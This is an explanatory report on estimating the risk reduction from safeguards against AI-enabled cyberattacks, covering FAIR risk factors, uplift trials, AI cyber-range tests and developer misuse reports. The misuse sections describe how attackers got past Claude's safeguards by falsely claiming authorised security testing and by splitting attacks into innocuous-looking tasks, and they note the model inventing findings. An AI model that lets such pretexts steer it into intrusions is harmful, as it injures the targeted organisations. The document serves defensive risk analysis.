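# Estimating risk reduction from safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks

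## How is the risk of cyberattack expressed as a number?

Developers of advanced AI models use safeguards to try to stop people from using the models for cyberattacks. They run classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block or flag the harmful ones. They also limit some models and capabilities to vetted users, monitor accounts, and ban the ones that attackers use. Safeguards cost money and can get in the way of legitimate users, so developers and regulators need to estimate how much harm safeguards prevent. The most common measure of harm is expected loss, which is the average amount of money that attacks would cost in a year if the same year could be repeated many times. The value of a safeguard is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it.

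An older formula for this quantity, annualized loss expectancy, multiplies the cost of one incident by the number of incidents per year. If an attack destroys a quarter of the value of a $200,000 database, one incident costs $50,000, and two incidents a year give an expectancy of $100,000. The formula is quick and may be enough for a firm with good records of past incidents. But the yearly number of incidents combines how often attackers try with how often they succeed, so an analyst cannot see which of the two a safeguard would change. Both inputs are also single values, so a reader cannot tell a guess from a count based on ten years of records.

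Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) splits the calculation further. Jack Jones created the model in the early 2000s, according to Tucker's *Expanding the FAIR Vision*. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, and the FAIR Institute, which Tucker manages, now publish versions of it.

### The factors of FAIR

The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, from November 2021, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". For expected loss, the definition unfolds into three multiplications:

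- risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude
- loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability
- threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action

Threat event frequency is how often attackers act against a target in a year, whether or not they succeed. A hacker's failed attack on a web server is a threat event but not a loss event. Before acting, an attacker has to come into contact with the target by chance, through some regular activity or by seeking it out. The probability that contact leads to an attack, called the probability of action, depends on what the attacker expects to gain, how much work the attack seems to need and how likely capture seems. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* gives the example of encrypting a database, which lowers this probability because thieves who find it encrypted expect more work to get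 anything useful out of it.

Vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack causes a loss. An analyst with good records can divide the number of losses by the number of attempts. Without such records, the analyst compares threat capability with resistance strength. Threat capability is the skill, time and resources that an attacker can bring, and resistance strength is how much of that the target's defences can withstand. FAIR measures both in percentiles of the attacker population, and vulnerability is the probability that capability exceeds resistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's defences hold against every attacker up to the 80th percentile, and that the attackers it faces are spread evenly between the 50th and the 90th. A quarter of that range lies above the 80th percentile, so a quarter of the attempts succeed.

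The percentile scale ranks attackers against one another, which is a drawback when estimating the effect of AI. If a new tool made every attacker better by the same amount, their ranks would not change, and the analyst would have to enter the improvement as a fall in the target's resistance.

The word "vulnerability" can also confuse, because most security specialists use it for a defect in software that an attacker can exploit. Calling such a defect a "software flaw" reserves "vulnerability" for the probability. The Open Group accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym for "vulnerability" in this sense, and the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) uses "susceptibility" instead. Tucker calls the two models otherwise "materially identical". The Open Group has since issued new editions, O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1. *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge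 and Certification Program* (Linford and Brouch, 2025) describes the changes as limited to the new governance function in a widely used US cybersecurity framework and small edits for consistency, so the names of the factors should be unchanged. An earlier revision did change terms on the loss side by removing the concepts of "primary risk" and "secondary risk", as the Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) explains.

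The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* illustrates the multiplication with two cases. A malicious insider who acts once in ten years and succeeds a quarter of the time causes an average of 0.025 losses a year, or one every 40 years. A firm that loses ten laptops a year, each with a 1% chance of exposing confidential data, has an average of 0.1 losses a year, or one every ten years. The institute mistakenly gives the laptop figure as one loss a year. The two loss rates differ by a factor of four, although the firm loses laptops 100 times as often as the insider acts.

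Loss magnitude is the cost of one successful attack. The Open Group lists six forms of it: lost productivity, response costs, asset replacement, fines and legal judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damaged reputation. Some losses follow directly from the attack, but others arise only if customers, regulators or investors react, so the analyst multiplies those by the probability of a reaction. For example, if a breach costs a firm $600,000 directly and has a 40% chance of leading to lawsuits costing another $1m, its expected magnitude is $600,000 plus $400,000, or $1m.

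### From one organisation to all victims

FAIR estimates risk from the perspective of the single organisation that owns the asset and bears the loss. *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, by Lebo, gives a typical result of a 5% probability that a company's employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5m. The company can compare that figure with the cost of preventing the leak.

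Attackers may use an AI developer's model against thousands of organisations with which the developer has no connection, and most of the damage falls on those organisations. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI risk in general extends beyond the developer to society at large. The developer therefore has to multiply frequency, vulnerability and magnitude for each relevant combination of attacker and victim, then add up the results.

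Adding up many separate FAIR analyses would not quite give the total risk to society. If one firm strengthens its defences and the attackers move to its neighbour, the first firm records a gain but society as a whole does not benefit. Some losses also count differently for society. A fine is a loss to the firm but not to society as a whole, because the money goes to the state. If thieves steal a customer's identity and the customer never sues or complains, the customer's loss does not appear in the firm's accounts.

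Counting attempts by attacker instead of by victim avoids the first of these problems, since an attempt that moves from one firm to another is still one attempt. The following example does this, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs its victims $1m:

100 groups × 20 attempts × 5% × $1m = $100m a year

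The groups make 2,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed. The $100m is the baseline risk, meaning the expected yearly loss if attackers had no useful help from AI. The AI-added risk is whatever unrestricted AI adds to that loss. The example skips contact frequency and the probability of action and starts from the number of attempts. This follows the Open Group's recommendation that analysts work at the highest level for which there are usable data, and break a factor into its parts only when that improves the estimate or when the decision depends on one of the parts.

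### Ranges and simulation

Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly, so The Open Group asks analysts for a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and the standard uses a test for this from Douglas Hubbard, who writes on measurement. The analyst imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. The first pays if the true value falls inside the range, and the second pays if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

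The analyst then chooses a distribution, which describes how likely each value in the range is. A uniform distribution treats all values as equally likely and suits cases where only the two ends of the range are known. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of high values and suits losses, since most are small but a few are enormous. To combine the distributions, a Monte Carlo simulation draws one random value for each input, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of possible yearly losses.

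The table shows the result of applying this to the baseline. The number of groups stays at 100, and the other three inputs have log-normal distributions with the same averages as before. These three inputs are assumed to vary independently.

| Input or result (all invented) | Average | Range that holds 90% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 9 to 37 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 2.3% to 9.2% |
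| Average loss per success | $1m | $0.18m to $2.8m |
| Yearly loss | $100m | $11m to $320m |

The average is still $100m, but about 70% of the simulated years cost less than that, and one in a hundred costs more than about $650m. Multiplying the three low ends gives less than $4m, and multiplying the three high ends gives about $940m. That range is too wide to be useful, because all three inputs fall in their top twentieth in only one draw out of 8,000. Nearly all the spread comes from uncertainty about the inputs rather than chance. If the inputs were exactly 20, 5% and $1m, and the attempts succeeded or failed independently, the number of successes would fall between about 84 and 116 in nine years out of ten.

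An average doesn't show how losses are spread across years, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks. The expected loss is $100m a year whether every year costs $100m or, on average, one year in twenty costs $1.05bn and the others cost $50m each. An insurer or a government would prepare very differently for these two cases, and the second is easy to misread. There is a 60% chance that ten years of records would contain no bad year, and an analyst who relied on those records would put the yearly loss at $50m, half the true average. Such records can also hide the effect of a safeguard. One that cut the cost of a bad year by $500m would lower the expected loss by $25m a year, but ten years of records would more likely than not show no effect.

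Analysts usually report the chance that losses will exceed some threshold alongside the average loss. The FAIR Institute gives the example of a 50% probability of losing more than $100,000 in the next twelve months. A loss exceedance curve plots the probability of exceeding each threshold.

The Open Group's standards assume independence, an assumption that deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It may be tolerable for one firm and one type of attack, but across a whole economy, a single flaw in popular software can expose thousands of firms in the same week, and a single AI model can help many attackers at once. These shared causes make very bad years more likely than in a simulation that treats victims as independent, even where the average stays the same.

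### Attackers and safeguards

The example treats all 100 groups as alike, but real attackers differ enormously. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 90 weak groups succeed in 2% of their attempts and cause $0.5m of damage per success, while 10 strong groups succeed in 32% and cause about $1.28m. The overall success rate is still 5% and the total is still $100m, but the strong groups now account for $82m of it. A measure that stopped every weak group and no strong one would prevent at most $18m. Any estimate of what safeguards achieve therefore has to specify which attackers they stop.

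A common scale for this is operational capacity, which runs from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set it out for the research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary under the same title that describes the range as running from opportunistic, financially driven criminals to highly resourced state operations. RAND still uses the scale in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which matches five levels of protection to the five capacities. The third level is the one that adds meaningful protection against organised cybercrime and insiders. The criminal groups in the example would probably be at OC3 or a little below.

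The scale classifies operations, so a state's cheap, hasty operation can rank well below OC5. Its ability levels are fixed, unlike FAIR's percentiles, which makes it better suited to recording that a tool has raised attackers from one level to the next. However, it was designed to judge how well an AI company can protect its own secrets, and the number of attackers at each level and how often they act have to come from other sources.

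The Open Group sorts defensive measures by the factor they change. Some keep attackers away from the target, some deter them, some make an attempt more likely to fail, and some limit the damage afterwards. Most measures of the third kind work by making the target more resistant. An AI developer cannot do that for strangers' networks, so its safeguards have to work on the attacker's side, and each of the three main kinds should act first on a different number in the example:

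- A classifier withholds help with the steps of an attack, which leaves the attacker less capable and should first lower the chance of success, the vulnerability.
- An access restriction keeps a capability from everyone except vetted users, which should first reduce the number of groups that can attack with its help, and so the threat event frequency.
- Monitoring, followed by account bans, should first reduce the number of AI-assisted attempts each group makes before it loses access, which also lowers the threat event frequency.

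These are starting points for an estimate, since a safeguard can affect more than one part of it. For example, a group that expects a classifier to block it may not try. The Open Group does not give monitoring its own category because monitoring can deter an attacker, allow someone to intervene before a loss, or shorten an attack that has already succeeded. None of the three safeguards can be expected to bring the total below $100m, the loss without any useful help from AI, because they can reduce only what AI adds.

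FAIR does not give the size of any of these effects. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that the original model does not describe how defensive measures change the factors and leaves the analyst to estimate this. The institute has since published an extension to describe these changes. A test of an AI model's hacking ability is also not enough on its own to determine the size of the effects. Touzet and colleagues point out that scores from such tests are inputs to a risk model, and that much published work on AI risk reports these scores without estimating likelihood or harm.

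### The objection about data

Critics of FAIR argue that its estimates rest on guesses. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the trade site Risk.net about banks' use of FAIR, reports this criticism and notes that frequency is particularly hard to estimate. Phishing emails reach a bank every day, but successful ransomware attacks and very large data thefts are relatively uncommon, so there are few cases from which to estimate a rate. Multiplying a poor estimate by two others does not make it more accurate, and expressing the result in dollars can make it look far more reliable than it is.

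The Open Group concedes most of this, including that no method can support its estimates well with data when events are rare. It replies that analysts have to express their ignorance in the ranges they give, where others can see and dispute it. A verbal rating of "high risk" also rests on guesses about frequency, but readers can't see them. The standard adds that the absence of events is a kind of data. For example, suppose attacks of a certain kind occur independently and at a constant rate. If ten years pass without one, a rate above about 0.3 a year becomes hard to believe, because at that rate the chance of ten years without an attack would be only 5%.

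Even an honest range can be too wide to help anyone decide. A range of $11m to $320m would not settle whether a safeguard that costs $50m a year is worth having. Analysts also learn to give good ranges by practising on questions with known answers, such as the wingspan of an airliner, and nobody can check in the same way whether an expert is well calibrated about attacks that have never happened. Attackers also change their methods, so a quiet decade may have little bearing on the next one.

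An error in the estimated frequency of attacks changes the estimate of the loss prevented in dollars by the same proportion, but it does not change the percentage prevented. Because the factors multiply, a measure that prevents a fifth of successful attacks also prevents a fifth of the loss, whether each group makes 10 attempts a year or 40. This assumes that the measure works equally well against attacks that cause small losses and attacks that cause large ones.

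## How much does AI help attackers in controlled tests?

To estimate the risk AI adds, an analyst has to know how much AI changes each factor in the calculation. Controlled tests mainly help estimate vulnerability, the chance that an attempt causes a loss. Researchers set hacking tasks for people with and without AI, or for AI models working alone, and count the completed tasks. They call the improvement from using AI "uplift".

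### People advised by chatbots

RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half, chosen at random, had access to AI and half worked without it, so differences between the groups can't come from better hackers choosing to use it.

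The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours for challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Three of the challenges were attack chains, in which a series of tasks adds up to a complete attack. The AI models, which participants used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

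In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed were not significant either.

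A result like this doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near 50%, chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 16 points in either direction in 19 trials out of 20. Only some of the 157 participants were novices, so the margin for them was wider, and their 18-point gap could be a real effect or chance. The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because almost nobody finished them and the completion rate doesn't capture help that got people only halfway.

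The models' safeguards were also active during the trial. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. AI-added risk is defined for unrestricted AI, so the trial probably understates how much the 2025 models could have contributed to it.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If they are right, AI might also draw in people who would otherwise never try hacking, which would raise threat event frequency. The trial could not measure this, because the researchers had recruited every participant to attack. The gain in speed could also raise frequency. An attacker who needs half the time could make twice as many attempts, but only if time was what limited the number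 of attempts.

### Agents that attack on their own

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, and a follow-up four weeks later made its results largely out of date. In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. They used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were both on sale to the public. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking into their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

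The models were newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents, meaning they carried out the attack themselves. A person advised by a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the commands, make sense of the error messages and decide what to ask next, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. An agent runs a command, reads the output and tries something else until it succeeds or exhausts its budget, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

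Sperisen and colleagues changed both the model and the way of working together, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence from a hacking contest suggests that the program around the model matters a good deal. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares the ten best human teams with 12 autonomous agents, built by combining four agent programs with three models. The strongest agent would have come second, after about four hours of running time and $95 in fees. Two of the models scored significantly lower in programs written specially for hacking contests than in general assistant programs such as Claude Code.

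No novices took part in the follow-up, since RAND researchers ran the agents, but the claim about novices is a reasonable inference from the simplicity of the prompts. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people may find installing Claude Code daunting, but they point out that a chatbot can help with that too. They also saw one model save time and money by using the progress another had left behind on a target. In a real attack, a firm that had only partly cleaned up after a break-in could be cheaper to break into again.

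The follow-up suggests that weak attackers' chance of success against unpatched, unmonitored systems has risen from close to zero to high. It provides much less evidence about systems with competent defenders.

Uplift trials will probably keep going out of date in this way, because recruiting and testing people takes months. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of such trials. The remedies they document include standard task libraries and versioned test set-ups, which would let researchers repeat a test when new models appear. RAND could update its findings so quickly because it already had the challenges.

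### Which attackers gain most?

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller experiment by Che, Poveda and colleagues, also looked at novices, specifically "script kiddies", opportunistic attackers who have little skill and depend on other people's tools. It tested ten models from four families on eight attack tasks that a novice might realistically try, each divided into steps. The models mostly produced complete, working code. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with AI-generated code and some with only the internet.

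Novices with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small experiment, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% probability that a random attempt with AI code would get further than one without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no effect. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks. Even the firmer result is hard to convert into vulnerability, because an attack that gets one step further but still fails may cause no loss.

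Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time even without help. But the result is consistent with the pattern in the RAND trial and with the results of a much larger contest.

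Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives results for 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box. The contest had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams. AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team solved more than the best AI team. The AI teams' advantage was largest on challenges of medium difficulty. They were slightly slower than human teams on average, but among the top teams they were several times faster.

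Teams in NeuroGrid chose whether to enter as human or AI teams, so it was not an experiment. Someone who has built a hacking agent and connected it to the platform is probably more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human teams that attempted a challenge solved none, which suggests that many of them were casual. By contrast, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a promotional account by the makers of an agent called CAI, claims that CAI solved 30 challenges in its first eight hours. The figure of 3.2 therefore reflects differences between the teams as well as the effect of AI. The figure for the top 5% excludes most of the casual teams and is probably closer to the effect of AI, but 5% of 120 is only six teams.

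Even if AI helps weak attackers most, strong attackers could account for most of the added harm. In the invented example, 90 weak groups cause $18m of damage a year and 10 strong groups cause $82m. Tripling the weak groups' success rate would add $36m a year, while raising the strong groups' success rate by half would add $41m. The attackers in the example are organised criminals, and neither study of novices can show how much AI helps them. The closest comparison to them here is the top of the NeuroGrid table.

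### How long a task can AI complete?

Tests of models working alone are cheaper than trials with people, and researchers can repeat them for every new model. AISI uses them to track a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then runs the model on every task and finds the task length at which it succeeds, for example, 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to complete 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

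AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimated that the horizon doubled roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

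The tasks are too easy to measure the newest models well. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI also timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. However, the trend before Mythos Preview doesn't seem to depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

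A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research had similar results. It used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. On these figures, an attacker who paid for five times as many tokens would have a tool that can handle tasks more than three times as long.

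Time horizons indicate vulnerability only indirectly, because doubling the horizon does not double the chance that an attack succeeds. If breaking into a certain kind of firm takes an expert 20 hours, an increase in the horizon from 16 to 32 minutes will hardly matter, but an increase from 16 to 32 hours could turn frequent failure into frequent success. Steady growth in the horizon can therefore cause a sudden jump in the risk to a particular group of targets.

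### Attacks on simulated networks

Most tasks in these sets test a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. The range has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without any login details, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

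In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes it as a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of Zero Energy runs reported in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

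| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

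With so few runs, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much less likely to be due to chance.

A modest gain on isolated tasks can also lead to a large gain in completed attacks, because a long attack requires success at many steps. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, and that a model had one try at each. A model that succeeded at 90% of steps would take over the network 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step it would succeed 30% of the time, and at 98.4% about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, so these figures are not estimates for any actual model.

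On Zero Energy, the models had to recover the stored password data of an administrator in the company's research division, and they received only that goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run. Both median costs are trivial next to the $1m loss per success in the example.

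AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results fit the definition of AI-added risk well but are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the same models. Some attackers can still get close to the test conditions by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AISI's tests, these models trail the best models by four to seven months.

### What the tests leave out

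None of these networks had human defenders. The Last Ones has few defensive tools and does not penalize models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alerts, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. The tests are therefore evidence mainly about what happens after an intruder is already in. They provide little evidence about how often attackers get in, particularly by deceiving employees, since the simulated company had no employees.

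Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of Zero Energy, cautioned that the results are not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test had no defenders, but that is little reassurance for a firm with old software and no one watching its alerts.

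Contests between attackers and defenders would fill part of this gap, but little work of this kind has been published. *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) describes 23 contests in which agents using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, attacked and defended. Agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases and fixed the software flaws on their own side in 54.3%. Defence no longer looked stronger when it counted as successful only if it kept the service running and stopped the attack completely. The model dates from May 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. The experiment still illustrates that AI can help both sides, and that success against a passive target may overstate the rise in vulnerability once defenders also use AI.

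Other features of the tests push the estimates down. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, a better agent program or a skilled human guiding the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An expert criminal working with an agent may be the most dangerous combination, and controlled tests have produced the least evidence about it.

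None of these designs can measure how many people will attack, or how often. Every participant and model attacked because a researcher or contest organiser set the task. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk assessments should also cover attackers' adoption of the tools. The tests can show changes that might affect attack frequency, such as lower costs and faster work, but they can't give a rate. They show even less about loss magnitude, since taking over a simulated network causes no real losses.

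### Putting a number on vulnerability

To use a range result in a risk estimate, an analyst can split vulnerability into stages and change only the stage that the test covers. In the invented example, 5% of attempts succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker gets into the network in 25% of attempts, has the skill to take it over from there in 50% of those cases, and finishes before anyone intervenes in 40% of the cases that remain:

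25% × 50% × 40% = 5%

The ranges mostly inform the 50%. If unrestricted AI raised it to 80% and left the other two stages alone, vulnerability would rise to 8%:

25% × 80% × 40% = 8%

If the number of attempts and the loss per success stayed the same, the expected yearly loss would be 100 × 20 × 8% × $1m, or $160m. The AI-added risk would be $60m a year.

Under these assumptions, even a model that took over every network it entered, a perfect score on the range, would raise vulnerability only to 10%. But the other two stages may not stay fixed. AI could help attackers get in more often by finding software flaws or writing convincing emails, and a faster attack leaves defenders less time to react. Defenders could also use AI to lower attackers' success rate at the last stage. The 8% is therefore best treated as the middle of a wide interval that includes values above 10% and values close to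 the original 5%.

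## What do real attacks show about AI's effect on frequency, success and loss?

An analyst needs records of real attacks to estimate how often they happen and how much victims lose. AI developers can see what users asked their models to do, but they seldom learn how much an attack cost the victim. Police forces and insurers know more about losses, but they usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI. This section excludes intrusions that laboratories' own agents carried out during tests in 2026, because they were not misuse by attackers.

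### The 2025 extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data, then demanded ransoms and threatened to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal skipped the traditional ransomware step of encrypting the victims' files.

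Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect to their employers' networks remotely. It collected passwords, helped during live break-ins and disguised malware as Microsoft programs. It also sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to suggest ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. In a file of standing instructions for Claude, the criminal set out attack methods and target priorities, and falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic later wrote that humans were still directing this operation.

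It is unclear how skilled the criminal was. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes someone with "limited technical skills", but it relies on Anthropic's account, which does not say this. The detailed instructions suggest at least some experience. If the criminal was a novice, the case is evidence that AI lets novices carry out serious attacks; otherwise, it may only show that AI lets a capable criminal attack more victims.

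The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, although Anthropic says demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. If all 17 organisations had received and paid a demand within that range, the criminal would have collected between about $1.3m and $8.5m. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. The victims' losses could be much higher than the ransoms, since even a firm that refuses to pay has to investigate the break-in, notify customers and perhaps face lawsuits.

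Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic named no victims and the ransom notes and instructions it published are simulated. Anthropic's use of "potentially" also leaves unclear how many of the 17 lost data.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected a second campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

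The group built a program that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude Code. Each task, such as scanning a network or testing a password, looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, which were moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a software flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes.

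Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but has not published the calculation. Requests peaked at several per second, so it is unlikely that people were typing them.

AI's share of the work gives only an upper limit on uplift. If AI does 80% of the work on every operation, the same staff could in principle run five times as many operations, and at 90%, ten times as many. The actual increase could be smaller for three reasons. The group mostly used existing open-source tools, many of which already automate tasks that nobody would do by hand. Claude's results also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them. And an espionage group may have a limited list of targets, in which case saving labour would not lead to many more attacks.

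The case also gives no usable success rate. A handful of successes out of 30 targets might be 10 or 20%, but nobody has published how often the same group would have broken into the same organisations without AI. The group selected high-value targets, so the rate would not carry over to ordinary firms.

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Jackson and colleagues describe the case using only Anthropic's report, so they do not independently confirm it. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and has an interest in convincing people that they need it. But it also reported two things that reflect badly on its model, that attackers had tricked it and that it had made things up.

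### Misuse reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes technical indicators for several cases, so outsiders can check more of its claims than they could for GTG-1002. The table gives the numbers of targets and intrusions where Anthropic reported them.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Intrusions reported |
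|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email stolen from at least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | 3 described |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal, campaign against AI companies | About 30 | Number not given |

The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, while the three described intrusions by the Chinese-speaking group amount to 6% of its targets. That gap probably has more to do with how targets and intrusions were counted than with the attackers' skill. Anthropic's total for the Russian espionage group includes organisations that appeared only in its planning or reconnaissance, which might not count as threat events in FAIR. Anthropic may also know of intrusions that it did not describe. So none of these ratios can replace the 5% or the 8% in the example.

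The reports describe fast attacks, but they don't show how much AI increases the number of attacks per year. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, more than the 20 attempts that each group in the invented example makes in a year. But four days of attacks can't establish a yearly rate, and Anthropic does not say how many companies the criminal could have attacked in that time without AI. Anthropic also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable ones.

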